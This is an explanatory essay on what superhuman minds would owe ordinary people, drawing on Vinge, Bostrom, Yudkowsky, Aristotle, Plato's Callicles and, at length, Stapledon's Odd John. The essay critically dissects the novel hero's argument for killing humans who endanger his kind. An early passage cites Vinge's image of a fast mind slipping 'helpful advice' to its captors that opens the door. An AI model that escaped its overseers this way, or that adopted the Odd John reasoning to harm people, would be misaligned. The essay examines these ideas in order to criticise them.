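# The moral obligations of superhuman minds toward ordinary people, in fiction and philosophy

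## What is meant by a superhuman mind

A superhuman mind is a mind, biological or artificial, that far exceeds every human in reasoning and understanding. Novelists have imagined such minds for more than a century, at first mostly as strange children in ordinary families and later as machines. They often ask what such a being would, from its own standpoint, owe to ordinary people, meaning those with normal human capacities. Philosophers ask what makes it wrong to kill, use or rule someone, and whether those reasons would still hold if the killer or ruler were as far above humans as humans are above dogs. The most developed fictional treatment of the question is *Odd John* (1935), by the British novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon, whose young hero offers reasons for killing ordinary people.

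A pocket calculator is not a superhuman mind under this definition, even though it beats everyone at arithmetic. Neither is Einstein, since other people can learn relativity. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sets a similarly high bar, defining a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

A mind could be superhuman in speed or in depth. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) calls a mind "weakly superhuman" if it thinks as a human does, only much faster. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. "Strong superhumanity" is a matter of depth,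 and Vinge admits that it is hard to say what it would be like. As a comparison, he asks whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, would arrive at one human insight in a thousand years of dog life. The distinction matters for ethics because a weakly superhuman mind would presumably use human moral concepts and work through human arguments faster, while a strongly superhuman one might act on considerations that no human could follow.

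### Intelligence, power, wisdom and goodness

Fictional superhumans seldom have intelligence alone, and readers easily confuse it with the other traits the author gives them. The most common of these is power, the ability to bring about what one wants. Power appears without superhuman intelligence in Philip Wylie's *Gladiator* (1930), which places an ordinary human mind in a superhuman body, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Superman*. The child prodigy in J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) is the reverse case. He has a vast intellect but takes no steps to protect himself from a hostile clergyman.

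Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns of extinction by AI, define intelligence as both predicting the world and steering it, and defend this definition in an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. A critic in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this merges understanding with acting. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps predicts a commute but cannot clear the traffic. Whatever the definition's merits for AI, separating the two is more useful for discussing obligation, because what someone owes depends partly on what they can do. A mind that foresaw a plague and could only speak would owe people a warning, while one that could also stop the plague might owe them much more.

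Wisdom, in the sense of judging well what matters and what to do about it, is harder to separate from intelligence, and Bostrom's definition includes "general wisdom and social skills". Novelists have still separated the two. In George O. Smith's *The Fourth "R"* (1959), a machine trains the intellect of a five-year-old, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Intelligence* praises the book for how it handles the gap between the boy's mature reasoning and his immature emotions.

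Fiction has portrayed superhumans as both morally better and morally worse than ordinary people. The hero of Noëlle Roger's *The New Adam* (1924) becomes brilliant through a gland implant and no longer hesitates to kill patients for experimental data. The furry Amphibian of S. Fowler Wright's *The Amphibians* (1925) exceeds humans in mind, body and morals. Joshua Glenn's *Radium-Age Supermen* (2010) lists both among the influential superhumans of the period. Cold superhumans are more common, and *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* suggests the reason may be sour grapes, since people dislike the thought of a minor place in the evolutionary scheme and half expect their successors to be cruel. If so, the pattern is no guide to real superhuman minds. A definition that mentions only reasoning and understanding rightly leaves open whether such minds would be good, because philosophers disagree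 about whether greater intelligence brings better morality.

### Who owes what to whom

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible. An adult who sees a stranger drop a wallet and pockets it is a moral agent because she could have handed it back, and people may blame her for keeping it. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and whose interests count for their own sake. The standard example, given on the discussion site EA Forum, is a baby, who cannot judge right from wrong but has a claim on the care of those who can. An obligation is something a moral agent must do, or must not do, to avoid acting wrongly. Someone who has promised to feed a neighbour's cat has an obligation to feed it, even if she would rather stay in.

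A being's moral status determines what protections it has for its own sake. A vandal who smashes a parked car wrongs the owner but not the car, because, according to *Moral Status*, a car has no interests to harm. A man who kicks a dog does wrong the dog. To treat a being as having moral status, we must protect it for reasons that concern the being itself. Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat humans, which gives animals no moral status. By the same reasoning, a superhuman mind that spared ordinary people only to keep itself gentle would not be treating them as having moral status.

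Many philosophers hold that persons, meaning beings with reason and self-awareness, have full moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, this status consists chiefly of a very strong presumption against killing them, experimenting on them or making them suffer, even to save several others. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help them and to treat them fairly. Two features of this view bear directly on superhuman minds. The reasons apply to every moral agent, "human, intelligent Martian, etc.", whatever its ties to the person, and on the account the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, how wrong it is to kill a being with full status does not depend on that being's intelligence.

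On the ordinary view, these together imply that a superhuman mind that is a moral agent has no more right to kill the man next door than his neighbours do. Anyone who disagrees must deny either that moral reasons bind such a mind as they bind people, or that ordinary people would keep their full protection beside it.

In *Moral agents*, the philosopher Vinit Haksar (1998) asks whether something could be a moral agent without being a moral recipient, his word for a patient. He thinks it probably could not, unless we use "agent" in a weak sense that covers robots and corporations without feelings. In that sense, an artificial mind could have duties to people who had none to it.

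### How the idea became thinkable

In an essay for Literary Hub, the fiction writer Ted Chiang asks what had to happen before anyone could write a novel about superhuman intelligence. Since at least Plato, Western thinkers had arranged the world in a fixed hierarchy, the Great Chain of Being, with plants at the bottom, then animals, humans, angels and God. It included minds greater than ours, but they were supernatural, and nobody expected humans to become angels over time.

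In the 1800s naturalists such as Lamarck began to suggest that organisms grew more complex over time, with humans at the top. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) presented evolution as a branching process without a goal, but most people took it for a line. According to Chiang, this popular misreading was what mattered, because a line that leads up to humanity can continue towards something "more than human without being supernatural". Nietzsche's prophet Zarathustra described a similar progression, predicting that man would be to the superman what the ape is to man, a laughing stock or a painful embarrassment.

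Attempts to measure intelligence came next. Darwin's half-cousin Francis Galton published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869, and in the following decades he timed people's reactions to gauge their mental ability. By 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet had a questionnaire for measuring children's intelligence, the ancestor of the IQ test. Once people think of intelligence as an amount, they can imagine having far more of it. Some cognitive scientists now prefer to speak of executive function or attentional control, and Chiang allows that "intelligence" may one day look like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. If so, no single scale runs from dog to human to superhuman, and a mind might far surpass people in some respects and fall short of them in others.

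Beresford's novel followed in 1911, and critics generally count it as the first fictional treatment of superhuman intelligence. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points to an earlier candidate, Luther Marshall's *Thomas Boobig* (1895), about a physical and mental giant of human birth, which also fits Chiang's chronology. Frankenstein's creature is harder to fit. Brian Attebery, in *Super Men*, counts him as an early superman, "smarter, faster, stronger, and bigger" than the humans who reject him, but Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, four decades before Darwin's book. Chiang's thesis probably survives in a narrower form, because Frankenstein made his creature, while evolution added the idea that nature might produce a successor to humanity on its own. As Black Gate's *Let's Found a New Species* notes, Stapledon based the mechanism in *Odd John* on the mutation theory that the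 botanist Hugo de Vries had proposed in 1901, which biologists no longer generally accept.

In a 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Three of the four depended on computer hardware, which was improving steadily, so he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He adopted an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans in all such activities could design a better one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". Vinge called the result the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working. The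 Singularity has since largely replaced the gifted mutant in science fiction, according to Chiang, and has spread from there to Silicon Valley.

The moral situation changed when writers began to imagine superhuman minds as machines. Beresford's and Stapledon's prodigies have human mothers, grow up among neighbours, and are badly outnumbered. A machine need not have these ties or weaknesses, and Vinge thought it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He proposed one moral principle for the new era, a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he remembered as Good's but could not trace: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He reported that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is so hard to say what the superior party would gain by following it.

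### The difficulty of writing such a mind

Vinge first met the problem as a fiction writer. In the 1960s he sent John W. Campbell, editor of the magazine *Analog*, a story about a human with amplified intelligence. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Yudkowsky later turned the lesson into a rule, given on the reference page *Vinge's Law*, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. The author would have to be able to think whatever such a character would think next.

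The same page draws a comparison with the chess computer Deep Blue. A spectator who could predict each of its moves could play as well as it does, but one who can't can still predict that it will win. That is somewhat reassuring in chess, because everybody knows what the machine is trying to do. It is less reassuring in ethics, because we are unsure what a superhuman mind would aim at and what it would think it owed to others.

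In *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025), on his site Classics of Science Fiction, James Wallace Harris calls Campbell's verdict silly and notes that Campbell himself published A. E. van Vogt's superman novel *Slan*. Harris argues that a person cannot imagine being a dog but can study a dog's senses and work out what it perceives. A novelist, he says, can likewise describe a superior mind from outside, by what it notices and does. But his best examples, such as the sleepless children of Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain* and the genetically selected workers of the film *Gattaca*, have only modest advantages. They show that a writer can portray somewhat better humans, while Campbell's remark was about minds further above ours. With van Vogt's heroes, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction complains, the reader often has to take the intelligence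 on trust.

Authors can partly work around the difficulty of writing characters smarter than themselves. They can spend months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, which is why speed is easier to portray than depth. They can also plant the solution in an earlier chapter, or simply decide that a clever-sounding plan works. Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* starts with a man of very low intelligence, so readers can follow much of his rise. Vinge advised keeping supermen offstage, or writing about them as children or in disguise.

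Writers usually kill the superhuman character early. Beresford's prodigy dies before he can do much. The scientist in Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved" (1931) and the transformed technician in John Taine's *Seeds of Life* (1931) both plan to master humanity, but degenerate or die first. Even Stapledon, who keeps his superhumans alive longer, has them choose death in the end. Chiang explains this habit as a solution to a narrative problem, so the deaths are poor evidence that such beings would be doomed, or would deserve to be. They also mean that readers learn more about what superhumans intend towards ordinary people than about how they would live alongside them for a thousand years.

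### Stories as thought experiments

A thought experiment is an imagined case used to test a claim. Galileo's falling bodies are the classic example. Aristotle held that heavier things fall faster. If so, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, and the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is also heavier than that stone, so it should fall faster. This contradiction counts against Aristotle's claim without anyone having to drop a stone. The *Introduction* (2014) to a journal issue on thought experiments quotes the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who called them "an occasionally potent tool" for understanding nature.

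The philosopher Catherine Elgin (1993), in *Understanding*, describes literary fictions as "aesthetic thought experiments". She explains that a story, like a model, can be false in most respects and still highlight the few features it shares with its target, just as a paint chip shows the colour of a wall but not its shape. She calls this exemplification. A story about a superhuman child may be wrong about heredity, brains and police procedure and still isolate the feature that matters, an enormous gap in ability between two parties whose interests conflict.

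Binini, Huemer and Molinari report that the philosopher David Egan is more doubtful, because people use thought experiments and fiction so differently. A philosopher who offers a thought experiment as a step in an argument must defend its assumptions, whereas a novelist need not defend anything. A reader who objected to *Odd John* because its premises lacked support would have misunderstood what a novel is. Binini and colleagues themselves argue that thought experiments can express a perspective on the world as well as deliver true propositions. That suits these stories well, because they put the reader on the receiving end of reasoning that humans normally apply to animals.

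Stories are most reliable when used to test principles. Suppose someone holds that greater intelligence entitles its possessor to use lesser creatures as it pleases. A novelist can apply the principle with humans as the lesser creatures, and readers who reject the result must give up the principle or find a relevant difference between the cases. Campbell's objection does not undermine this use of stories, because a reader can judge whether a character's reasons for killing or ruling people are good without knowing whether any real superhuman mind would offer them.

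A story cannot establish how a superhuman mind would reason or behave, which is also why critics object to the use of fiction as evidence about AI. A story's moral verdict is not correct just because the author has made it feel correct. Early writers in the genre mostly sided with their superhumans, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests that they did so because they despised the society around them and because writers "frequently credit themselves with a proto-superhuman viewpoint". Fiction is most limited when it depicts a strongly superhuman mind. If such a mind had moral reasons that no human could grasp, no human author could write them down, so fictional superhumans can only give arguments that ordinary people have thought of.

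## Odd John's argument for killing ordinary people

Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) is a novel written as a biography of John Wainwright, an English doctor's son. John spends eleven months in the womb, finishes with mathematics before he can walk, and kills a policeman at nine. At eighteen he founds a colony of people like himself on a Pacific island, and at twenty-three he dies there with every other colonist. The narrator calls such people "supernormals", but John prefers *Homo superior*, a term the narrator uses as a joke.

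Readers learn John's reasons only through the narrator, a journalist and family friend who adores him. John uses the narrator as his agent for years and nicknames him Fido. Ewing (2023), in *Odd John by Olaf Stapledon*, points out that the narrator plays down murder and even genocide, and suggests that John may have put him under hypnotic influence. The suspicion is fair, since the colonists later blur the memories of boatloads of sailors and make one naval commander loyal to them. But John gives his argument at some length, and readers can judge it without trusting the narrator.

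### The policeman

At nine, John wants money and experience, so he takes up burglary. He learns part of the craft by chatting with the local constable, Smithson, whom he likes. One night John is climbing out of a rich shopkeeper's house with the wife's jewels in his pockets. He is hanging by his fingertips from a timber when Smithson shines a torch on him, recognises him and tells him, kindly enough, to come down before he breaks a leg.

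As John tells it years later, he hung there for about three seconds. He already thought of himself as belonging to another species, and he now concluded that his task was to "advance the spirit" on this planet, either by taking charge of humanity or by founding a finer type. Arrest would end his independence. He considered killing himself or giving himself up, but rejected both as betrayals of the task. Halfway down the drainpipe, he asked after Smithson's sick wife. Smithson said that she was doing badly and that he wanted to get home, which John says made matters worse. John then dropped onto Smithson and stabbed him through the heart.

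John hated killing Smithson, and compares the feeling to the disgust he once felt when he had to kill a tame mouse. But the feeling stopped once he had decided, and no remorse followed. He explains that the self that had foolishly taken up burglary was gone, and that his new self felt no shame for it, only a wish to make amends. The closest he came to making amends that night was walking to Smithson's house to kill the widow, who had cancer and would be heartbroken, but he gave up because the lights were on.

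This justification is weak even if everything John believes about his species is true. Smithson threatened him with arrest, not death, and John admits that his own childishness had created the danger and that he had "only a very dim idea" at the time of what the spirit was or how anyone might advance it. He killed a friend for a purpose he could not describe, and he became certain of that purpose just when he needed an excuse. Most people who noticed themselves reasoning this way would distrust their conclusion. John's defenders could answer that he had been forming the idea for some time and that a crisis can show people what they care about. That would make him sincere, but it would not give anyone else a reason to think he was right.

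### John's mission and his use of people

After the killing, John becomes gentler with those around him and more calculating. He sells household inventions and speculates in shares through the narrator, whose name and bank account hide John's involvement. He encourages the narrator's love affair, partly out of friendship and partly, the narrator thinks, because he would rather have a free hound in his service than "a chained and hungry wolf". He gets workshop equipment through a man whose secrets he could report to the police, and he fakes illness on a Cabinet minister's doorstep to study the minister. Later he deliberately breaks one of humanity's strongest taboos, partly to prove to himself that human morality does not bind him.

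John is also capable of real affection. He plays for hours with Judy, a neighbour's six-year-old, mends her toys and defends her against anyone unkind. When asked why, he says he is fond of her as he is fond of sea-birds, because she does simple things with style. He expects her to lose that style when she grows up and has to do difficult things, because he thinks *Homo sapiens* is good at simple things like fishing but hopeless at civilisation.

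John feels responsible for those he is attached to, and the narrator says that he can serve people in trouble "with surprising humility and devotion". He therefore doesn't quite fit the account in *Mutants, Supermen, New Soviet Men, and Homo Superior*, a blog essay on the novel, which presents it as natural that a superior species would feel no moral obligation to an inferior one. But he cares for people as a kind owner cares for an animal, and nobody can claim that care from him as a right. John killed Smithson even though he liked him.

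In his teens John studies politicians, scientists, priests and philosophers, and decides that humanity cannot be helped. He compares the species to a spider climbing out of a basin, where each step up makes the slope steeper until the spider falls. He expects a world war within fifteen to twenty years that will end civilisation, and he thinks he could probably prevent it by taking power. He refuses, saying "I might as well spend my life chicken-farming," because running human affairs would use up the abilities he needs for his real work.

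If what someone owes depends on what they can do, John's refusal to try to stop the war may be the gravest thing he does, since the war would kill far more people than he murders. Yet the narrator only calls him arrogant and never challenges him about the people who would die. Readers tend to notice the murders and pass over the refusal, perhaps because few people think they are obliged to give up their life's work for strangers. John's refusal is harder to excuse than theirs would be, because he believes he is the one person who could stop the war.

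After watching a football crowd bellow over a disputed goal, John concludes that he matters more than the other sixteen hundred million people on earth put together, but only because of the work he could do. "I don't matter on my own account," he tells the narrator, and he is as ready to die for the work as to kill for it. This is in some ways more dangerous than selfishness, because a selfish person at least knows when he is taking something for himself, whereas John can regard every life he takes as a sacrifice to something higher, for which he would also give his own. He alone decides what the work is worth, and even some supernormals doubt it. Two of the oldest and wisest, the Egyptian boatman Adlan and the Tibetan monk Langatse, prefer contemplation to founding a new world.

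### Pity in the wilderness

By this time John is so disgusted by human beings that he can hardly bear their company. He goes alone into the Scottish Highlands, buries his clothes and lives for months on what he can catch. He falls seriously ill and nearly starves. After watching a stag for weeks, he leaps onto its back from a rock and kills it with a homemade wooden dagger tipped with bone, a great feat that, to his surprise, leaves him weeping.

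In the mountains, John's disgust with ordinary people turns to pity. Since infancy he has been able to look at his own pain from outside and almost enjoy it, and he now realises that they cannot do this with their griefs. He comes to see human beings as noble and even lovable creatures, higher than any beast but usually untrue to the best in themselves. He compares humanity to a stag, which has its own dignity as long as nobody puts it in a situation beyond its powers. He thinks running a machine civilisation is beyond humanity's powers, as driving a car is beyond a stag's.

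John's pity does not make him less willing to kill, and his killing of the stag helps to explain why. He admired the animal, saluted it in his heart and pitied it because it was doomed, and then he killed it. Looking back, he says of the stag that "his death was his life's crown". He has learned to feel reverence for a creature while stabbing it, and he can feel the same reverence for people he kills.

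John also returns from the mountains believing that pain and evil have their place in the beauty of the whole, because they "deepened and quickened the universe". He applies this belief to his own suffering, and years later he faces the loss of everything he loves with something like joy. But anyone who thinks of suffering this way has less reason to prevent it. By John's own account, the people he will kill cannot see their suffering as beautiful, which is why he pitied them.

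### The *Frome* and the island

John sets out in an atomic-powered yacht to find others of his kind. He sails with Ng-Gunko, a boy from the Ethiopian mountains with a gift for machinery; Lo, a girl from Russia; and an infant supernormal. North of the equator they find a British steamer, the *Frome*, foundering in a storm. The rescue nearly sinks the yacht. One lifeboat capsizes, and they save two of its men and take the other boat in tow. When the weather clears, the two men begin to wonder about these odd children and their engine. They are grateful and promise to speak up for their rescuers at the public inquiry into the ship's loss.

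The three supernormals discuss this by telepathy. John then shoots both guests with a pistol and steers the yacht around the lifeboat while Lo and Ng-Gunko kill everyone in it with rifles. They throw the bodies to the sharks, scrub the blood from the boat and sink it.

Later the colonists find the island they want, which is uncharted. The few people who live there by fishing welcome them with a feast. John calls the islanders "simple and attractive creatures". He considers erasing their memories and moving them elsewhere, but the technique is unreliable and their arrival anywhere would raise questions. He also considers keeping them as domestic animals, but decides this would degrade them and hamper the colony. So when the islanders' religious dancing is at its height, he has Lo dance for them. Then he announces that the visitors are gods who need the island, and tells the islanders to build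 a pyre, lie down on it together and gladly die. Men, women and children obey, and the colonists burn the bodies.

### The defence in five premises

When the narrator hears about the *Frome*, he is revolted. He compares the killing to the judicial, political and religious murders of human history, which always seemed righteous to those who committed them. John takes the charge seriously. His answer, with its steps separated, runs as follows:

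1. It is wrong to kill beings of one's own mental order, even for the loftiest purpose.
2. Beings of a higher mental order may kill beings of a lower one that endanger them or their work, as people kill wolves and tigers.
3. John's kind stands to human beings as human beings stand to great apes.
4. The survivors of the *Frome*, though innocent, endangered John's kind and the new world it meant to found.
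5. Nothing short of killing them would have removed the danger.

John concludes that the killing was right and that refusing would have been cowardice of the spirit. He states the first four premises more or less openly. He implies the fifth when he says that his group first tried to wipe the men's memories and failed.

The conclusion follows from the other four premises without the first. John uses the first premise to answer the narrator, by explaining why human executions are crimes and killing the sailors was not. It also sets him apart from Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov, who thinks that extraordinary men may break laws that bind everyone else. John offers one rule for everybody, under which equals must spare each other and may kill dangerous inferiors. Most readers already follow something like this rule with animals. To reject John's conclusion, anyone who accepts the rule for wolves has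 to show that the third, fourth or fifth premise is false, or find a morally relevant difference between the sailors and the wolves.

### Testing the defence against the book

One such difference is the kind of danger involved. People shoot wolves that attack them or their flocks, whereas the sailors were going to give truthful and friendly evidence at an inquiry, and John fears that publicity would ruin the venture. He says that humans would destroy his kind if they understood it, and later events partly support him. Yet when the British find the colony, they offer to evacuate everyone and treat them well, and the Soviet government invites them to settle in Russia. The colonists refuse because, John says, "there is no life for us apart". He is defending their way of life together, which may be worth a great deal, but a threat to it is not an attack on anyone's life.

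Another difference is that humans, unlike wolves, can promise to keep a secret, even if they sometimes break the promise. When two climbers found John in his Highland cave, he asked them to tell no one, and they promised. One of them told the narrator, and was wretched about it. So John has some reason to doubt such promises, but the narrator himself keeps John's secrets for years.

The third premise depends on what John means by a mental order. He looks for an ability to see each thing "on its eternal side", not for intelligence alone. He counts James Jones, an asylum patient who barely speaks and cannot look after himself, as one of his own kind, but excludes a man who can do sums at lightning speed. Yet after a cathedral service he guesses that about a fiftieth of the congregation felt something remotely like this, and he tells the narrator that it begins with the pleasure of watching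 a sea-bird. So by his own account there is no sharp line between the two kinds. He is also not superior to humans in everything. A common swindler cheats him out of a large sum, and Lo, who loves Jane Austen, tells him that *Homo sapiens* still has a lot to teach him about personality. Chiang's doubt about whether intelligence forms a single scale applies to "mental order" at least as strongly. Even if there were a clear gap, John would still have to show that a wide gap in mind brings a gap in moral status.

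John's own behaviour also counts against his argument. After defending himself, he looks at the narrator "almost pleadingly", as if he wanted approval. The narrator decides that this is affection and not guilt, which may well be true. But John has also just given him reasons, and asked him to imagine what he and his wife would do in a world of violent apes. People do not argue with an ape about whether they may shoot it. By arguing, John treats the narrator as someone he owes a justification, and the men in the lifeboat could have followed the argument just as well. John also takes the narrator's judgment seriously, unlike people who explain themselves to their dogs without expecting the dog to find a flaw. He becomes thoughtful only when the narrator has raised a point worth considering, and as a boy he changed how he treated a friend after seeing the narrator's disgust. In the end the narrator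 neither approves nor condemns, because he thinks John must see something he is too stupid to see.

Even the rule against killing one's equals has exceptions. On the island, a colonist named Hsi Mei goes violently mad and attacks her mate, Shahîn, in their boat, and a shark then mauls her. He nurses her for three weeks, decides that she will never recover, and kills her in her sleep, on a day when she has recognized him and reached out her hand. John says only that Shahîn knows best. Perhaps the rule allows mercy killing. Or perhaps Hsi Mei lost her place in the higher order when her mind failed, in which case a supernormal is safe only while others judge her sane.

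The defence does not cover the islanders, who were no danger to anyone. John's complaint is that they would "interfere with our plans". To excuse their deaths, his second premise would have to be that a higher order may kill a lower one whenever the lower one is in the way. People do clear animals from land they want to farm, so the comparison is uncomfortably close. But many who would shoot a wolf among their sheep would not exterminate a harmless species for a building site, especially if they could look for another site.

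For their research into breeding, the colonists bring a young woman from the Tuamotu islands, remove an embryo from her and kill her while she is under the anaesthetic. Usefulness has now replaced danger as their reason to kill. Lo later works out how to get embryos without harming the mothers, so the colonists could have spared this woman by waiting. The narrator reports that his moral indignation was "violent though short-lived".

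He himself comments that he cannot defend the pyre, but that white colonisers would have done worse. They would have given the islanders prayer books, rum and European diseases, put them to work for a pittance, and mourned them once they were all dead. This is a strong reproach to Europe, but it does not justify what John did, since the cruelty of a slow massacre would not make a quick one acceptable. If anything, the comparison weakens John's case, because the colonisers also believed that they were superior to the people they found and had a better use for the land. John recognises this attitude in other people. He writes from Cape Town that it is "delicious" to watch whites treat blacks as an inferior species, yet a few months later he clears an island of its people on the same principle.

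John would answer that the whites were wrong about who was superior and that he is right. He might be, but he judges his own case, as they did, and everyone who agrees with him either belongs to the colony or is under its influence. Ewing thinks Stapledon meant to shock readers and show them how inhuman the next stage of evolution might look to ordinary people. He adds that a decade later, after the Nazis, no writer could have had a hero make such choices without openly condemning them.

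### Shên Kuo's case for restraint

British ships eventually find the colony. When one commander orders the colonists aboard, John warns him that anyone the sailors seize will die, and two colonists drop dead at their touch. The ship withdraws. Soon afterwards Ng-Gunko announces that he has designed a ray that could destroy a battleship forty miles away, and the others confirm that the design would work. John's defence of the *Frome* killings seems to require them to build it, since the colony is in danger from beings of a lower order. He has even told the narrator that his kind would wipe out humanity if it could.

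Shên Kuo, a frail Chinese colonist of about John's age, opposes the weapon. He argues that building it would take all the colony's energy, and that using it would unite humanity against them, with no peace until they had conquered the world. They would spend their formative years on a great slaughter and come out of it "hopelessly distorted in spirit". They would then be unfit to found a better species or to practise what they call worship, a disciplined appreciation of the universe that they have come to regard as their most urgent task. He thinks it would be wiser to give up the weapon and finish as much of that task as they can before humans destroy them. The proposal causes the worst conflict of wills the colonists have known, but after a silent meeting of many hours they all accept it, including John and Ng-Gunko.

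Shên Kuo does not mention any right of ordinary people to live, or what the war would do to them. Humanity is spared because the colonists are young and have something better to do. If they were thirty years older, he says, they might be mature enough to get through a decade of war without serious harm to themselves. Like Kant's reason for being kind to animals, Shên Kuo's argument gives those it protects no moral status.

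Shên Kuo fears that killing humans would ruin those who did it because they would spend years absorbed in violent practical work, and he could say as much about a ten-year war against locusts. On a more generous reading, his fear might reflect a sense that the killing would be a great wrong, since it is not obvious why it should ruin the killers if it were really like culling wolves. But if Stapledon wanted to make this stronger point, he gave it to no one in the debate.

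Ordinary people in the novel reason about danger just as John does. Six powers send ships to arrest the colonists, who confuse most of the officers and win them over by telepathy. A Japanese officer resists and tells his colleagues that the colonists are not children but devils who will one day destroy them, and that "The world will be for them, not for us." He is applying John's fourth premise to the colonists, and he has better evidence for it than John had against the sailors. If danger alone justified killing, each side could rightly kill the other. John's side has the stronger case only if the colonists are a higher order, which is the claim he has most trouble supporting. To their credit, the colonists do not complain of injustice when they are about to be attacked, and think of the attack as they would of an avalanche.

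Despite their decision, the colonists are still willing to use violence. Several governments secretly hire a gang to destroy the colony. To gain a few more days for their work, the colonists terrify the first landing party so badly that its members attack one another with knives, guns and teeth, and several die. After the gang flees for the third time, the colonists gather at their power station and blow it up. The island sinks, and the sea sweeps half the crew of the gang's ship overboard.

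## Claims to be exempt from common morality

John offers the narrator a rule that he thinks everyone should accept. Other people who believe in superior beings have made a simpler claim, that such beings are exempt from the moral rules that bind ordinary people. This exemption would belong to the being itself, unlike an ordinary exception. An ambulance driver may go through a red light because the permission comes with the job, so anyone else who takes over the ambulance may do the same.

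People have defended claims to be exempt from common morality by appealing to a superior nature, a superior purpose, or the absence of any peer. John appeals to the first two when he defends his killings. The three grounds would not all justify the same exemption. A purpose excuses only the acts that serve it, so a scientist who might be justified in killing for a great discovery would not be justified in killing for personal convenience. A superior nature, if it exempts anyone, does so whatever their purpose. A being without peers might be exempt from the rules that equals make for one another, such as taking turns in office, and still be bound by any moral rule that does not depend on equality.

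### Aristotle's god among men

The classic statement about a being without peers is in Book III of the *Politics*, where Aristotle weighs the claims of the rich, the well-born, the virtuous and the many to rule a city. He argues that only qualities a city needs, such as wealth, free birth, justice and courage, can support a claim to office. In the same way, the best flute should go to the best player, even if someone else is taller or has nobler parents, because height and birth don't improve the playing. He then notices that each claim implies more than the people making it want. If the rich should rule because they are richer, the richest man should rule all the others, and the same goes for birth and virtue.

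In chapter 13 Aristotle accepts this consequence for virtue. He argues that if one man so exceeds everyone else in virtue and political ability that no comparison is possible, treating him as an equal citizen would be unjust to him, because laws are for people who are equal in birth and capacity. Such a man is like "a God among men", and such men are "themselves a law". Anyone who tried to legislate for them would get the answer that the lions in a fable gave the hares, who had demanded equality for all. Aristotle doesn't quote the answer, but by tradition the lions asked the hares where their claws and teeth were.

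Greek democracies ostracized, or banished, citizens who became too powerful. Aristotle sees some justice in this, comparing it to a chorus master dropping a singer who drowns out the rest. But he thinks nobody would say that a city should expel a man for outstanding virtue, or make him take his turn at being ruled, which would be like claiming to rule over Zeus. He concludes that the only option left is for everyone to obey such a man gladly as king for life, and he reaches the same conclusion in chapter 17.

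This exemption is narrow. Aristotle places the man above the city's laws and its rotation of offices because of his virtue, and he counts justice as a virtue. He also separates kings, who rule for the common interest, from tyrants, who rule for their own. A man who used his freedom to rob or kill his subjects would lose his claim to it. Intelligence alone would not justify the exemption either. In Book I, Aristotle observes that humans are born with weapons meant for intelligence and virtue, which they can turn to the worst ends, and that without virtue man is the most savage of animals. Superhuman intelligence would give a mind of doubtful character more power to do harm. In the same passage he says that anyone who has no need of society must be "either a beast or a god", so a mind's lack of peers does not show which of the two it is.

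Aristotle gives good reasons against one-man rule. Many people judging together may do better than the wisest one, just as a feast that every guest contributes to is better than a dinner one person provides. Passion also distorts the judgment of even the best rulers. He answers the first objection by supposing a man who surpasses all the others put together. Probably no human ever has, but a superhuman mind might, at least in ability. David Hume later gave another version of the idea that justice holds only among rough equals, basing it on power rather than virtue.

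### Callicles and natural justice

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles, an ambitious Athenian aristocrat, argues against Socrates that ordinary justice is a trick of the weak. He says the many make the laws for their own advantage and tame the best and strongest by teaching everyone that it is shameful to want more than a fair share. If a man of great ability broke free, he would become their master, and Callicles says this would be natural justice.

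The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* breaks Callicles' argument into steps. People can learn what is naturally just by observing nature. They should look at animals and at relations between states, where human conventions have no hold. There the strong dominate the weak, so it is naturally just for the strong to rule the weak and have more than them. The reasoning is valid, but most modern philosophers would reject the first step, because facts about what happens do not by themselves show what ought to happen. Callicles thinks that real justice favours the superior, so he is appealing to superior nature rather than asking to be exempt from justice.

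Socrates replies that the many are evidently stronger than the gifted few, since they keep the few down. It follows, he argues, that the laws of the many are good by nature, and the many believe that justice is equality. Callicles has to explain that by "superior" he means intelligent about public affairs and brave enough to carry out plans. Socrates then asks whether such people should have more food, clothes, or land. Callicles is scornful at first, but eventually says that a superior man should let his appetites grow as large as possible and satisfy them, and that pleasure is the good. This undermines his position, because fools and cowards sometimes enjoy at least as much pleasure as the intelligent and brave, and if pleasure makes people good, they are then at least as good as their superiors.

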